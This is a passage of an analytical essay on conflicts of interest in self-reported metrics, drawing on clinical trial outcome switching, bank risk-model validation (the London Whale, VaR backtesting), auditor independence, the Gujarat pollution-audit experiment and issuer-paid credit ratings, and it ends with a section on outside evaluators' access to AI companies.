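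Blinding is harder to copy. The people who label conversations don't need to know which version of a model produced them, and this is easy to hide. But the product team usually checks its own metrics every day, so it can nearly always tell which new definition would improve them.

The closest answer trials have is a dated amendment that gives reasons for the change. If the hypothetical chatbot company wanted to adopt the definition that excludes a quarter of its harmful cases, it would publish the old and new wording, the date, the reason, who approved the change and which data the team had already seen. The new definition would apply only to later weeks, and for a period the company would report the rate under both the old definition (0.029%) and the new one (0.022%).

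The same system can handle newly noticed harms. Trials have exploratory endpoints, which can suggest a finding but not prove one. A company that notices a new kind of harm in March could start counting it at once, label the count exploratory, and fix a definition and threshold for data from April onward. The company would then test its suspicion on data it had not used to form that suspicion.

Health researchers do something close to this when they track a measure over time to see whether a new policy shifts it, and they often report different outcomes from the ones they planned. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* examined 42 such studies and found at least one discrepancy between the planned and reported outcomes in 31 of them. Researchers justified only 28% of the discrepant outcomes. The same problem appears in cohort studies, which follow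 groups of patients without assigning treatments at random. According to *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*, researchers switched outcomes in 48% of the studies it covers, and where the direction could be judged, 77% of the switches favoured significant results. Data that arrive continuously, like a company's chat logs, seem to give researchers at least as much room to choose outcomes as a trial does.

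Trial researchers also neglect to file amendments even when a procedure exists. Of the Danish trials that Chan and colleagues studied, 51 had major discrepancies, but researchers formally amended a primary endpoint in only 2 cases. An amendment rule for AI metrics would need someone to compare versions of a metric and object to unexplained changes.

Comparing a trial's planned and final outcomes is now cheap. Ying and colleagues had language models do this for 150 trials, at an estimated cost of $0.13 to $1.80 per trial depending on the model. Their method caught 97% of the changes. A company's metrics could be checked the same way if it published every version in a fixed format, including routine details such as the date on which counting stops. In VIGOR, those dates were in a plan that the editors say neither they nor the academic authors had seen. If Merck had published the plan in February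 2000, anyone could have asked why stomach events were counted for an extra month, before the company stood to gain from the answer.

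## Checking risk models inside banks

A bank has to keep revising its risk measures because its investments and the markets change every day, whereas a clinical trial can keep the same endpoint throughout. Large banks also calculate some of the numbers used to limit their own business. That makes them the closest precedent for companies that monitor their own AI products.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their assets with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Riskier assets require more capital. Since the late 1990s, regulators have let large banks measure some of this risk with their own models, once a supervisor has approved the models. A lower risk estimate lets a bank lend or trade more with the same capital.

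For trading, the classic measure is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $100 million, it expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. VaR does not show how much larger the losses on those days could be. The result depends on how much past data the modellers use and how far they assume that gains on one position offset losses on another, so honest modellers can disagree.

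### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. One trader's positions were so large that he became known in the market as the London Whale. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. JPMorgan released its own inquiry into the losses in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report that March.

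In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for four days in a row. The traders could have reduced their positions, but the bank temporarily raised the limit instead, with the approval of its chief executive, Jamie Dimon. Meanwhile the office hurried to finish a new VaR model, which it wanted because it believed the old one overstated its risk. It gave the job of building it to one of its own analysts, who had never built a VaR model before.

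JPMorgan had a separate Model Review Group to check risk models, and it approved the model at the end of January. The office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach of the VaR limit even though the traders had not reduced their risk.

The reviewers had relied largely on the office's own test results, and the office lacked the data for the full backtest that bank policy required. They also knew that the model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied figures by hand. They asked the office to automate this, but it never did. JPMorgan's investigators found some evidence that the reviewers had sped up their work because of the breach, and thought that doing so might have made them more willing to overlook flaws.

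One of the flaws was a formula error. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. For a rise from 4% to 5%, it gave 1/9, or 11%, instead of 1/4.5, or 22%. The error made markets look about half as volatile as they were.

The portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. In April JPMorgan told investors that the office's average VaR for the quarter had been $67 million, without mentioning that it had changed the model. On May 10 it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. The bank later paid about $1 billion in fines to US and British regulators.

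In addition to the VaR warning, another of the bank's measures indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed this estimate as "garbage", but it proved remarkably accurate. Between January and April, the office exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times. Routine reports to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main federal supervisor, mentioned the breaches and the new model, but the agency did not follow up on them at the time.

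The office may have sincerely believed that the old model was too strict. Even so, if the new model had doubled the reported risk, people would probably have started looking for a mistake within hours. Instead, it halved the reported risk when the office badly needed a lower number, and the error went uncorrected until the losses became public. Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 had a similar weakness, because the company questioned only the employees who had given the inconvenient answer.

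### Whether banks underestimate their own risk

The best evidence of how often conflicts of interest bias banks' risk estimates comes from comparing two banks' estimates for the same borrower when only one of them gains from a low estimate. A scandal at one bank cannot show how common the problem is.

From 2007, German banks could choose to base the capital they held against loans on their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default within a year. Banks that chose this method moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, therefore, one bank's estimate for a company could determine how much capital that bank needed for its loan, while another bank's estimate for the same company did not. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares these two kinds of estimate.

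For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default rates were 22 to 29% lower for loans where the estimates determined how much capital the bank needed. This reduced the required capital for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5%. The banks charged similar or higher interest on these loans, and similar or higher losses followed, which suggests that the banks knew the loans were no safer. If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

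The default estimates were also lower at banks that were short of capital, which had the most to gain. Innocent modelling errors would not obviously follow that pattern. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues put the gap between estimated and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

The banks do not seem to have lowered estimates they had already made. An existing loan's estimate did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new method, and the gap was wider for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law. A loan officer's doubts about a borrower's management, for example, are hard for a supervisor to verify, and a bank has less reason to include them in its model once doing so would raise the capital it must hold. The researchers accept that other explanations are possible, and they did not weigh the harm against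 the benefits of the extra lending that the reform allowed.

Matthew Plosser and João Santos made a similar comparison in the United States in 2014, using large loans that several banks had made jointly. The banks in each loan estimated the same borrower's risk of default, and those with less capital gave lower estimates. Differences between loans cannot explain this result, because the banks held parts of the same loan. Across a portfolio, the gap in estimates could reach one percentage point, enough to raise a typical portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third.

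The evidence on trading risk is more mixed. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted how often banks lost more than their reported value at risk (VaR). Such losses became substantially more common in the quarter after a bank's capital fell. In the paper's first draft (2014), a fall of one standard deviation in capital led to three times as many. Underreporting was especially frequent when the whole financial system was under strain, so the figures are least informative when accuracy matters most, according to the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015).

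A struggling bank's losses might also exceed its risk estimates because markets were unusually volatile, even if it hadn't underreported its risk. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a point in the international rules at which the gain from underreporting jumps. The results supported deliberate underreporting.

Some banks overstate their risk. Christophe Pérignon and two colleagues reported in 2008 that losses at Canada's six largest banks had exceeded VaR on only 2 of 7,354 trading days. An accurate 99% VaR would have been exceeded on about 74. The banks may have given too little credit for positions that offset each other. A conflict of interest does not determine whether a bank will overstate or understate its risk, but in the German and American loan studies, estimates were lowest where banks gained most from low estimates.

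### Independent validation and effective challenge

Banks have long had specialised staff whose job is to find fault with models, a remedy that most AI companies lack. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, set the US standard for 15 years. It defined a model broadly, as a method that uses statistical, economic or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates.

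Validators first read the design documentation and asked whether the model's theory, data and assumptions suited its purpose. For a VaR model, that would include rebuilding the calculation from its description, which should reveal an error such as using a sum instead of an average. They then compared the model's forecasts with actual results from a period its builders had not used to develop it. Once the model was in use, they kept checking whether it still suited the bank's products and markets. Banks were to review every model at least once a year.

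Under the 2011 guidance, validators were generally people who neither built nor used the model and did "not have a stake in whether a model is determined to be valid". Builders could do some of the testing, since they often know a model best, but an independent party had to review their work critically and run additional checks.

The Federal Reserve wanted banks' risk models to face "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed and objective people that leads to changes. It held that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have poor incentives if their bonuses depend on the trading desk's profits, lack competence if they can't follow the mathematics, and lack influence if traders can ignore their findings.

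Large banks usually place validators in the risk department, under a chief risk officer who is not responsible for trading profits. The 2011 letter did not prescribe a reporting line. When a model had serious problems, senior management was to make sure that the bank adjusted the model's results, restricted its use or relied on something else. The detailed guidance attached to the letter added that control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. If they lack that authority, the business can keep using a model that validators have criticized.

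JPMorgan had much of this structure in January 2012. A separate group reviewed the office's new model and had to approve it before use. But the group approved the model with known defects after the office promised to fix them later. It could have withheld approval until the office automated the spreadsheets, and the old model would have stayed in force until then.

### How well validators withstand pressure

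Banks rarely publish the models that their validators reject, so outsiders see validation's failures more easily than its successes. The German loan study offers indirect evidence of such failures. The banks' risk staff had to validate the default models continually and supervisors had to approve them, yet the estimates were too low. Many of these banks had more than 100 models and thousands of settings, so a small bias in each would have been hard to find.

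Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank sent teams into 65 banks for about 200 investigations of models already in use. The teams recorded more than 5,800 shortcomings in models that each bank's own validators had been responsible for checking. As a result, the banks' risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital they must hold, rose by about €275 billion, or 12%. Some of that increase came from the central bank's stricter reading of the rules, not from errors that internal validators had missed.

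Other research suggests that the standing of risk staff matters. In 2013, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored US banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was among the bank's best-paid executives. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers, so the study can't prove that the officers caused the better results.

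### The 2026 guidance

On April 17, 2026, the US banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a new letter, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge, which should come from people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. The agencies also explicitly name conflicts of interest, giving the example of model builders and validators with different incentives.

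In other respects the new guidance is looser. It drops both the general expectation that validators have no stake in the verdict and the annual review. How often a bank validates a model now depends on factors such as the model's purpose and method, the limits of the data, and how often and how much the bank changes the model. The agencies write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". JPMorgan's experience partly supports them, since its separate review group did not prevent the failure. But an outsider can check who a validator reports to much more easily than how rigorous the review was.

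A bank may also use a model before validation is complete if, for example, it has "an urgent business need". It should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. In some emergencies an unvalidated model is better than none, but JPMorgan's traders could also have described their limit breach as an urgent business need.

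The guidance is also not binding. The agencies will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor control of models. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance does not cover generative AI, such as a chatbot that advises a bank's customers, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. A footnote excludes both as "novel and rapidly evolving" but applies the principles to other AI models, such as a conventional machine-learning model for spotting fraud. For tools outside the guidance, the agencies expect banks to determine appropriate controls through their general risk management.

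The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, has the same exclusion. The agency said in the bulletin that a request for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, would follow "in the near future". The request was still only planned on July 9, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The most developed US standard for checking models inside companies therefore does not cover the kind of AI that most chatbot companies sell.

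### Backtesting and its penalty

Backtesting depends less on a validator's willingness to object, because it starts with a count. Each day the bank compares its trading result with its forecast value at risk (VaR), and it counts the days in the last 250 on which it lost more than that. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, attached a penalty to the count. A bank's capital requirement for trading risk was its VaR times a multiplier, which rose with the number of those days.

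| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Capital for a reported VaR of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | $300 million |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | $340 million |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | $350 million |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | $365 million |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | $375 million |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | $385 million |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | $400 million |

(The rules used a ten-day VaR for capital and a one-day VaR for the count, a difference that the example ignores.)

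An accurate 99% model should produce 2.5 breaches on average. The committee allowed up to four because the number varies by chance, and even an accurate model has an 11% chance of five or more. Ten or more breaches put a model in the red zone. An accurate model has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of that, so supervisors could presume that a model in the red zone was wrong.

The penalty makes understating VaR costly because losses exceed a lower forecast more often. Suppose a bank's true VaR is $100 million but it reports $90 million. With four breaches or fewer, it needs 3 × $90 million = $270 million of capital, $30 million less than if it had reported the true figure. A fifth breach raises the requirement to 3.4 × $90 million = $306 million, which eliminates the saving. If daily results follow a bell curve, the average outcomes are as follows:

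| Reported VaR (true VaR $100 million) | Expected breaches a year | Chance of five or more | Average capital requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.5 | 11% | $305 million |
| $90 million | 4.5 | 48% | $294 million |
| $80 million | 7.8 | 89% | $294 million |
| $50 million | 31 | Nearly 100% | $200 million |

The multiplier cancels most of the capital saving from a modest understatement. But it raises capital by at most a third, so a bank that halves its VaR, as JPMorgan's office did, would still need much less capital even in the red zone. The stronger deterrent is the supervisor's response, which can include ordering the bank to fix the model or withdrawing permission to use it. Under the committee's newer standard, a trading desk with more than 12 breaches of its 99% measure in a year must calculate its capital with a standard formula instead.

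The penalty is also weaker because it comes later. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes a choice between lower capital now and a higher penalty later, if the supervisor detects the understatement. A bank short of capital today may choose lower capital now, which fits the pattern that Begley and colleagues found. Supervisors can also forgive breaches. In 2020 the European Union let them disregard breaches caused by the pandemic's market turmoil, provided the model was not at fault. That was fair to banks with sound models, but supervisors had to judge which models were sound.

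Backtesting works well for trading because banks get a new result every day. Evidence about loans arrives more slowly. Suppose a bank reports a 0.38% chance of default for each of 1,000 companies when the true figure is 0.5%. The bank would predict about four defaults a year and see five on average, but chance alone typically moves the number up or down by two. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so a bank whose estimates are much too low can go several good years without failing a test.

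## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A bank's model validators are its own employees, but an outside firm must audit a listed company's accounts. US law has required such audits since the 1930s. The company still chooses the audit firm, pays it and can replace it, so the auditor has a conflict of interest too. Psychologists have run experiments on how this conflict affects auditors' judgement. In one Indian state, economists changed who chose and paid the auditors and measured the effects.

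### Deliberate accommodation and unnoticed bias

Economists usually treat a lenient audit as a choice. Suppose an audit firm makes $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five more years, but will lose it if the firm objects to the client's accounts. Approving the accounts is worth $5 million. If the chance of discovery is 2%, only a penalty above $250 million makes objecting more profitable ($5 million ÷ 0.02). On this view, a regulator can make auditors honest by raising the penalty, raising the chance of discovery, or reducing what an honest auditor stands to lose.

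A large audit firm also risks its reputation with every other client, so the real penalty can be very high. But the career of the partner in charge of the audit may depend on that one client.

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues think that deliberate corruption is the exception. In their theory of "moral seduction", pressures build gradually and most professionals don't notice how far their conclusions have shifted. For example, an auditor accepts a practice at the edge of the rules in the first year. The next year the client goes slightly past the edge, and the auditor lets it pass, partly to justify the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation to avoid admitting the two earlier mistakes, and by the fourth the auditor and client are hiding the violation together.

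They offer this as a hypothesis about how the audit firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Andersen had an internal group to hold its auditors to professional standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's advice on Enron.

Auditors who sincerely believe they are objective have little reason to change when threatened with punishment. Max Bazerman, one of the theory's proponents, therefore told US regulators that neither training nor tougher penalties would work. He argued in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence* that the only remedy was to remove the conflict.

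### Three experiments on bias

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that looked for this kind of bias. The first involved 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle, such as how much of a lifetime membership fee a shop should count as this year's revenue. Half read that they were the company's auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its figures 29% of the time, and those working for the investor did so 21% of the time.

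That is a difference of 0.4 approvals per auditor over the five cases. If the role had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise about 4% of the time.

When the auditors also gave their own view of the right figures, those working for the company leaned in its favour, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published statistics for this result are inconsistent, because the test statistic of 4.07 implies a p-value of about 0.046 but the paper reports 0.081. The two groups' averages fit the higher p-value better. The experiment is therefore better evidence that auditors go along with a client's figures than that they arrive at biased figures themselves.

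These auditors had reasons to be unusually strict. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction. They rejected nearly three quarters of the accounts, whereas real audits usually end in approval. The bias might be larger when auditors are less cautious, but real auditors can also face lawsuits, which the experiment left out.

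The other two experiments each used 112 paid volunteers in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each of them. All four read the same file about a company for sale. After advising their client, each adviser gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued it at $14 million, and an adviser whose estimate came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

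In one of these experiments, each adviser received a flat fee, a share of the client's gains, or the chance of further business. Sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, and the type of pay made no significant difference to the gap. In the last experiment, all advisers received a flat fee, but some never met their client, some sat next to them, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. Sellers' advisers still averaged $16.5 million and buyers' advisers $11.3 million, and closeness to the client made no significant difference to the gap. Acting for one side was apparently enough to bias advisers who gained nothing from that side's success.

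The advisers were partly aware that their role influenced their estimates. In the experiment on pay, they rated its influence at 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, but they underestimated the effect. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, less than a third of the actual gap between their estimates and the professors'. In the last experiment, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the estimates were.

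Incentives might still remove bias, despite these results. The reward was only three dollars, and Moore and colleagues never tried a larger one. The advisers had also just given their clients advice, and may have stuck to it to appear consistent.

### The argument over reform

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It made chief executives and chief financial officers personally responsible for their company's accounts and set up a board to inspect audit firms. It also restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to companies they audit. By 1999, the major accounting firms were earning 66% of their revenue from services other than auditing. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues considered the act insufficient. For example, its restrictions on consulting left out tax advice, and it required companies to change the partner in charge of the audit every five years but not the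 audit firm.

Nelson (2006), in *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, objected that this criticism paid too little attention to the companies. An audit can fail only if the company misstates its accounts and the auditor lets the error through. Suppose 10% of companies submit misstated accounts and auditors miss 30% of those. Then 3% of published accounts are wrong. If fear of prosecution halves the number of misstatements, the figure falls to 1.5% even if auditors are no more independent. Nelson wanted more research before any further reform.

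In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. They added that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to defend a system that benefits auditors financially. Even if so, that doesn't answer the point about companies' incentives. The campaign group POGO, in its report *Accounting's Big Lie*, quotes Moore as calling the idea of truly independent audits under the current system "laughably implausible".

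The two sides also disagree about how to read studies that find no effect. A commentator in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do accountants who act as consultants take greater care or cut corners* says the data do not clearly show that firms that did a lot of consulting produced worse audits. Moore (2005), in *Conflicts of Interest in Accounting*, warns that a study can miss a real effect because its sample is small or its measures are poor. The warning is sound, and it applies to Moore's own later experiments. Each had 56 advisers across six conditions, or about nine per condition, too few to rule out an effect of pay or closeness.

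### Whether disclosure helps

Regulators often respond to a conflict of interest by requiring people to disclose it. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed banning auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit. After heavy lobbying by the accounting firms, it settled for weaker rules, which from February 2001 required most public companies to disclose what other services they had bought from their auditor. The disclosure rule didn't prevent the Enron scandal, but Enron had already been misstating its profits for years, so this wasn't a fair test.

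Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which advisers helped other people estimate an unknown value and earned more if the estimate was high. The advisers exaggerated more when the people they advised knew about this incentive. According to Cain and colleagues, they did so because they felt that disclosure made exaggeration fair and because they expected listeners to discount their advice.

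Suppose an adviser thinks something is worth $100 and would normally say $110. After disclosing a conflict of interest, the adviser says $125 to allow for the listener's suspicion. The listener knows the direction of the bias but can't tell its size. If the listener takes off only $5, the estimate ends up at $120, further from the truth than it would have been without disclosure.

Disclosure's effect on advisers has replicated better than its effect on listeners. Sunita Sah repeated the main study of advisers from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, and again found more biased advice after disclosure, but little or no sign that disclosure changed how people used the advice. Six experiments in Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *The Burden of Disclosure* suggest that people can trust advice less after a disclosure and still feel more pressure to follow it, because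 they feel obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests.

Disclosure works better when investors can also punish bad advice. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) let investors decide whether to invest at all, and let some of them pay to punish an adviser for bad advice. Disclosure alone did not make these advisers more biased, but it did not reduce their bias enough either. When disclosure was combined with the power to punish, bias fell markedly. Investors in the experiment could be certain that a punishment they chose would be carried out. Shareholders seldom have that certainty, because they may learn that an audit was lenient only when the company fails.

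Competition for clients may keep advisers honest. Deck and Tracy argue in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that it may make mandatory disclosure unnecessary. But competition helps only if clients want the truth. A company choosing an auditor may prefer a lenient one, in which case competition makes the problem worse.

### The Gujarat experiment

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required factories likely to pollute heavily to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row. But competition had pushed the average fee down to about $480, while a proper audit cost about $800 at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

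*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and randomly assigned about half to the new rules.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
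| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, about $480 | A central pool, $900 on average |
| Chance of a backcheck | None announced | 20% |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

A backcheck is an unannounced repeat measurement by another party. Here, staff from engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor did. A 20% chance of a backcheck is a stronger deterrent than it sounds because the risk accumulates across visits. An auditor who falsifies ten visits, each with an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, has an 89% chance of at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

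In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700. Average pay stayed at $900.

Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers also ran surprise backchecks at plants under the existing system. Auditors had reported that soot and dust from boilers were within the legal limit at 93% of plants, and between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants. The backchecks found 59% of plants above the limit and only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 56% of the backcheck readings were within the limit, against about 85% of the auditors' readings, which means auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

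The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors signing up for the new system can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. It seldom closed a plant or cut off its power for exceeding the limit slightly, but it did so or threatened to in more than 70% of cases where a reading was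 over ten times the limit.

The result for pollution is less certain than that for false reports because it partly depends on a few extremely high readings at plants under the existing system. When the researchers capped these readings, the fall in pollution shrank to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap. However, they had good reason to think the readings were genuine, since the same plants had bad records and high levels of other pollutants.

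Duflo and colleagues estimate the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. They also caution that the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

### Whether incentives can remove bias

The researchers tested the new system only as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without backchecks, auditors could take the higher pay and go on inventing readings. Even with backchecks, a reputation for leniency would still win business if factories chose their own auditors.

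The timing of a jump in reported pollution provides some separate evidence on accuracy pay. When the pay began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the existing system, interrupting a steady decline. All auditors in the new system got the pay at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise.

Duflo and colleagues present the experiment partly as a test of the view in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* that auditors with close ties to a client cannot be impartial. The results count against a strong version of that view, in which incentives cannot overcome the bias that comes from working for clients, because the same firms reported very differently under different rules.

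But much of the false reporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate, because an auditor knows when nobody has taken a reading. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that incentives can reduce auditors' deliberate accommodation of clients, but much weaker evidence about sincere bias. The experiment also fits Bazerman's advice to eliminate the conflict, because the factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

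A backcheck also requires something definite to check. A second team can remeasure the smoke from the same chimney, but a second accountant who values a rarely traded asset differently may just have a different opinion. Monitoring a chatbot involves both kinds of work, because an outsider can recount the flagged conversations but may reasonably disagree about which were harmful.

### Inspecting the auditors

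The nearest US equivalent to backchecks is inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created. Its inspectors examine the files from a selection of an audit firm's past audits, and the board can penalise the firm. The inspectors mostly judge whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, whereas the colleges in Gujarat took the measurements again.

Some countries, including China, long refused to let the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspect audit firms on their territory. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, comparing those the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a company might fail and reported more weaknesses in financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that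 refuse inspections may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the prospect of an inspection makes auditors stricter even when the client pays them.

In 2020 Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after the inspections began. Investors apparently trusted the figures more, though that doesn't prove the figures were more accurate.

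Inspections are much less effective if auditors know in advance which files the inspectors will choose. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained the board's confidential inspection plans through former board employees and revised past audit work before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges over this and over staff cheating on training exams.

The act also required a committee of independent directors to hire the audit firm and approve its fees, in order to reduce executives' influence over auditors. An audit manager interviewed by Clements, Neill and Stovall (2012) for *Inherent Conflicts Of Interest In The Accounting Profession* said that senior executives often still had considerable influence over both decisions. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with the researchers' own limited contact with such committees.

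Some critics wanted companies to change their audit firm regularly. Moore and Bazerman (2012), in *How can we prevent another Enron or worse*, complained that the oversight board was still only discussing the idea, and that few of the investors who would benefit attended the meetings. The board later dropped the idea. The European Union has required rotation since 2016, usually after ten years, with extensions in some cases. Rotation interrupts the gradual slide that moral seduction theory describes, but the company still picks the next auditor, and Gujarat's three-year limit did not make its audits reliable.

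Clements and colleagues mention two more radical options. Stock exchanges could pay for audits from the fees they charge listed companies, or a government agency could assign and pay the auditors. A new auditor needs time to learn a large company's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that in financial auditing such assignments might need to last longer than a year.

### Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

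Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but since the 1970s the largest agencies have mainly charged the issuer, meaning the company or government borrowing the money. The agencies switched at different times, which allowed researchers to compare the two arrangements.

Moody's began charging issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did so in 1974. In a 2012 paper, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from the 1970s. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was mainly among bonds with higher expected fees or lower quality, where an agency had more to gain from being generous. Changes in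 the economy can't easily explain this pattern, since they would have affected both agencies.

Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results. One compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. The other examined one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that assigned them. The gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades.

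An issuer can also ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the one whose view is most favourable. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement for agencies to receive payment upfront, which made this kind of shopping less attractive. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate certain complex securities, an arrangement closer to the Gujarat system. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never put it into effect.

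## Outside evaluators at AI companies

Outside evaluators depend on AI companies more for access than for money. METR, the best-known evaluator, charges nothing, but it needs access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. A company that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the evaluator back. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators much more access, but the companies still largely control the terms.

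Earlier terms were stricter. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 under nondisclosure agreements and could not tell outsiders what it had found. It later asked people not to call the work an audit. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which disclosed this requirement (METR, 2026).

METR's spring 2026 review of Anthropic's February Risk Report criticised the staff survey, and Anthropic had a general veto over that review. METR still got useful evidence for its work on the report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

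The veto also covered a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report, under terms agreed before the company widened METR's access. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's willingness to criticise a company that could veto its reviews is reassuring, but the public sees only the reviews that such a company allows.

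### METR inside Anthropic

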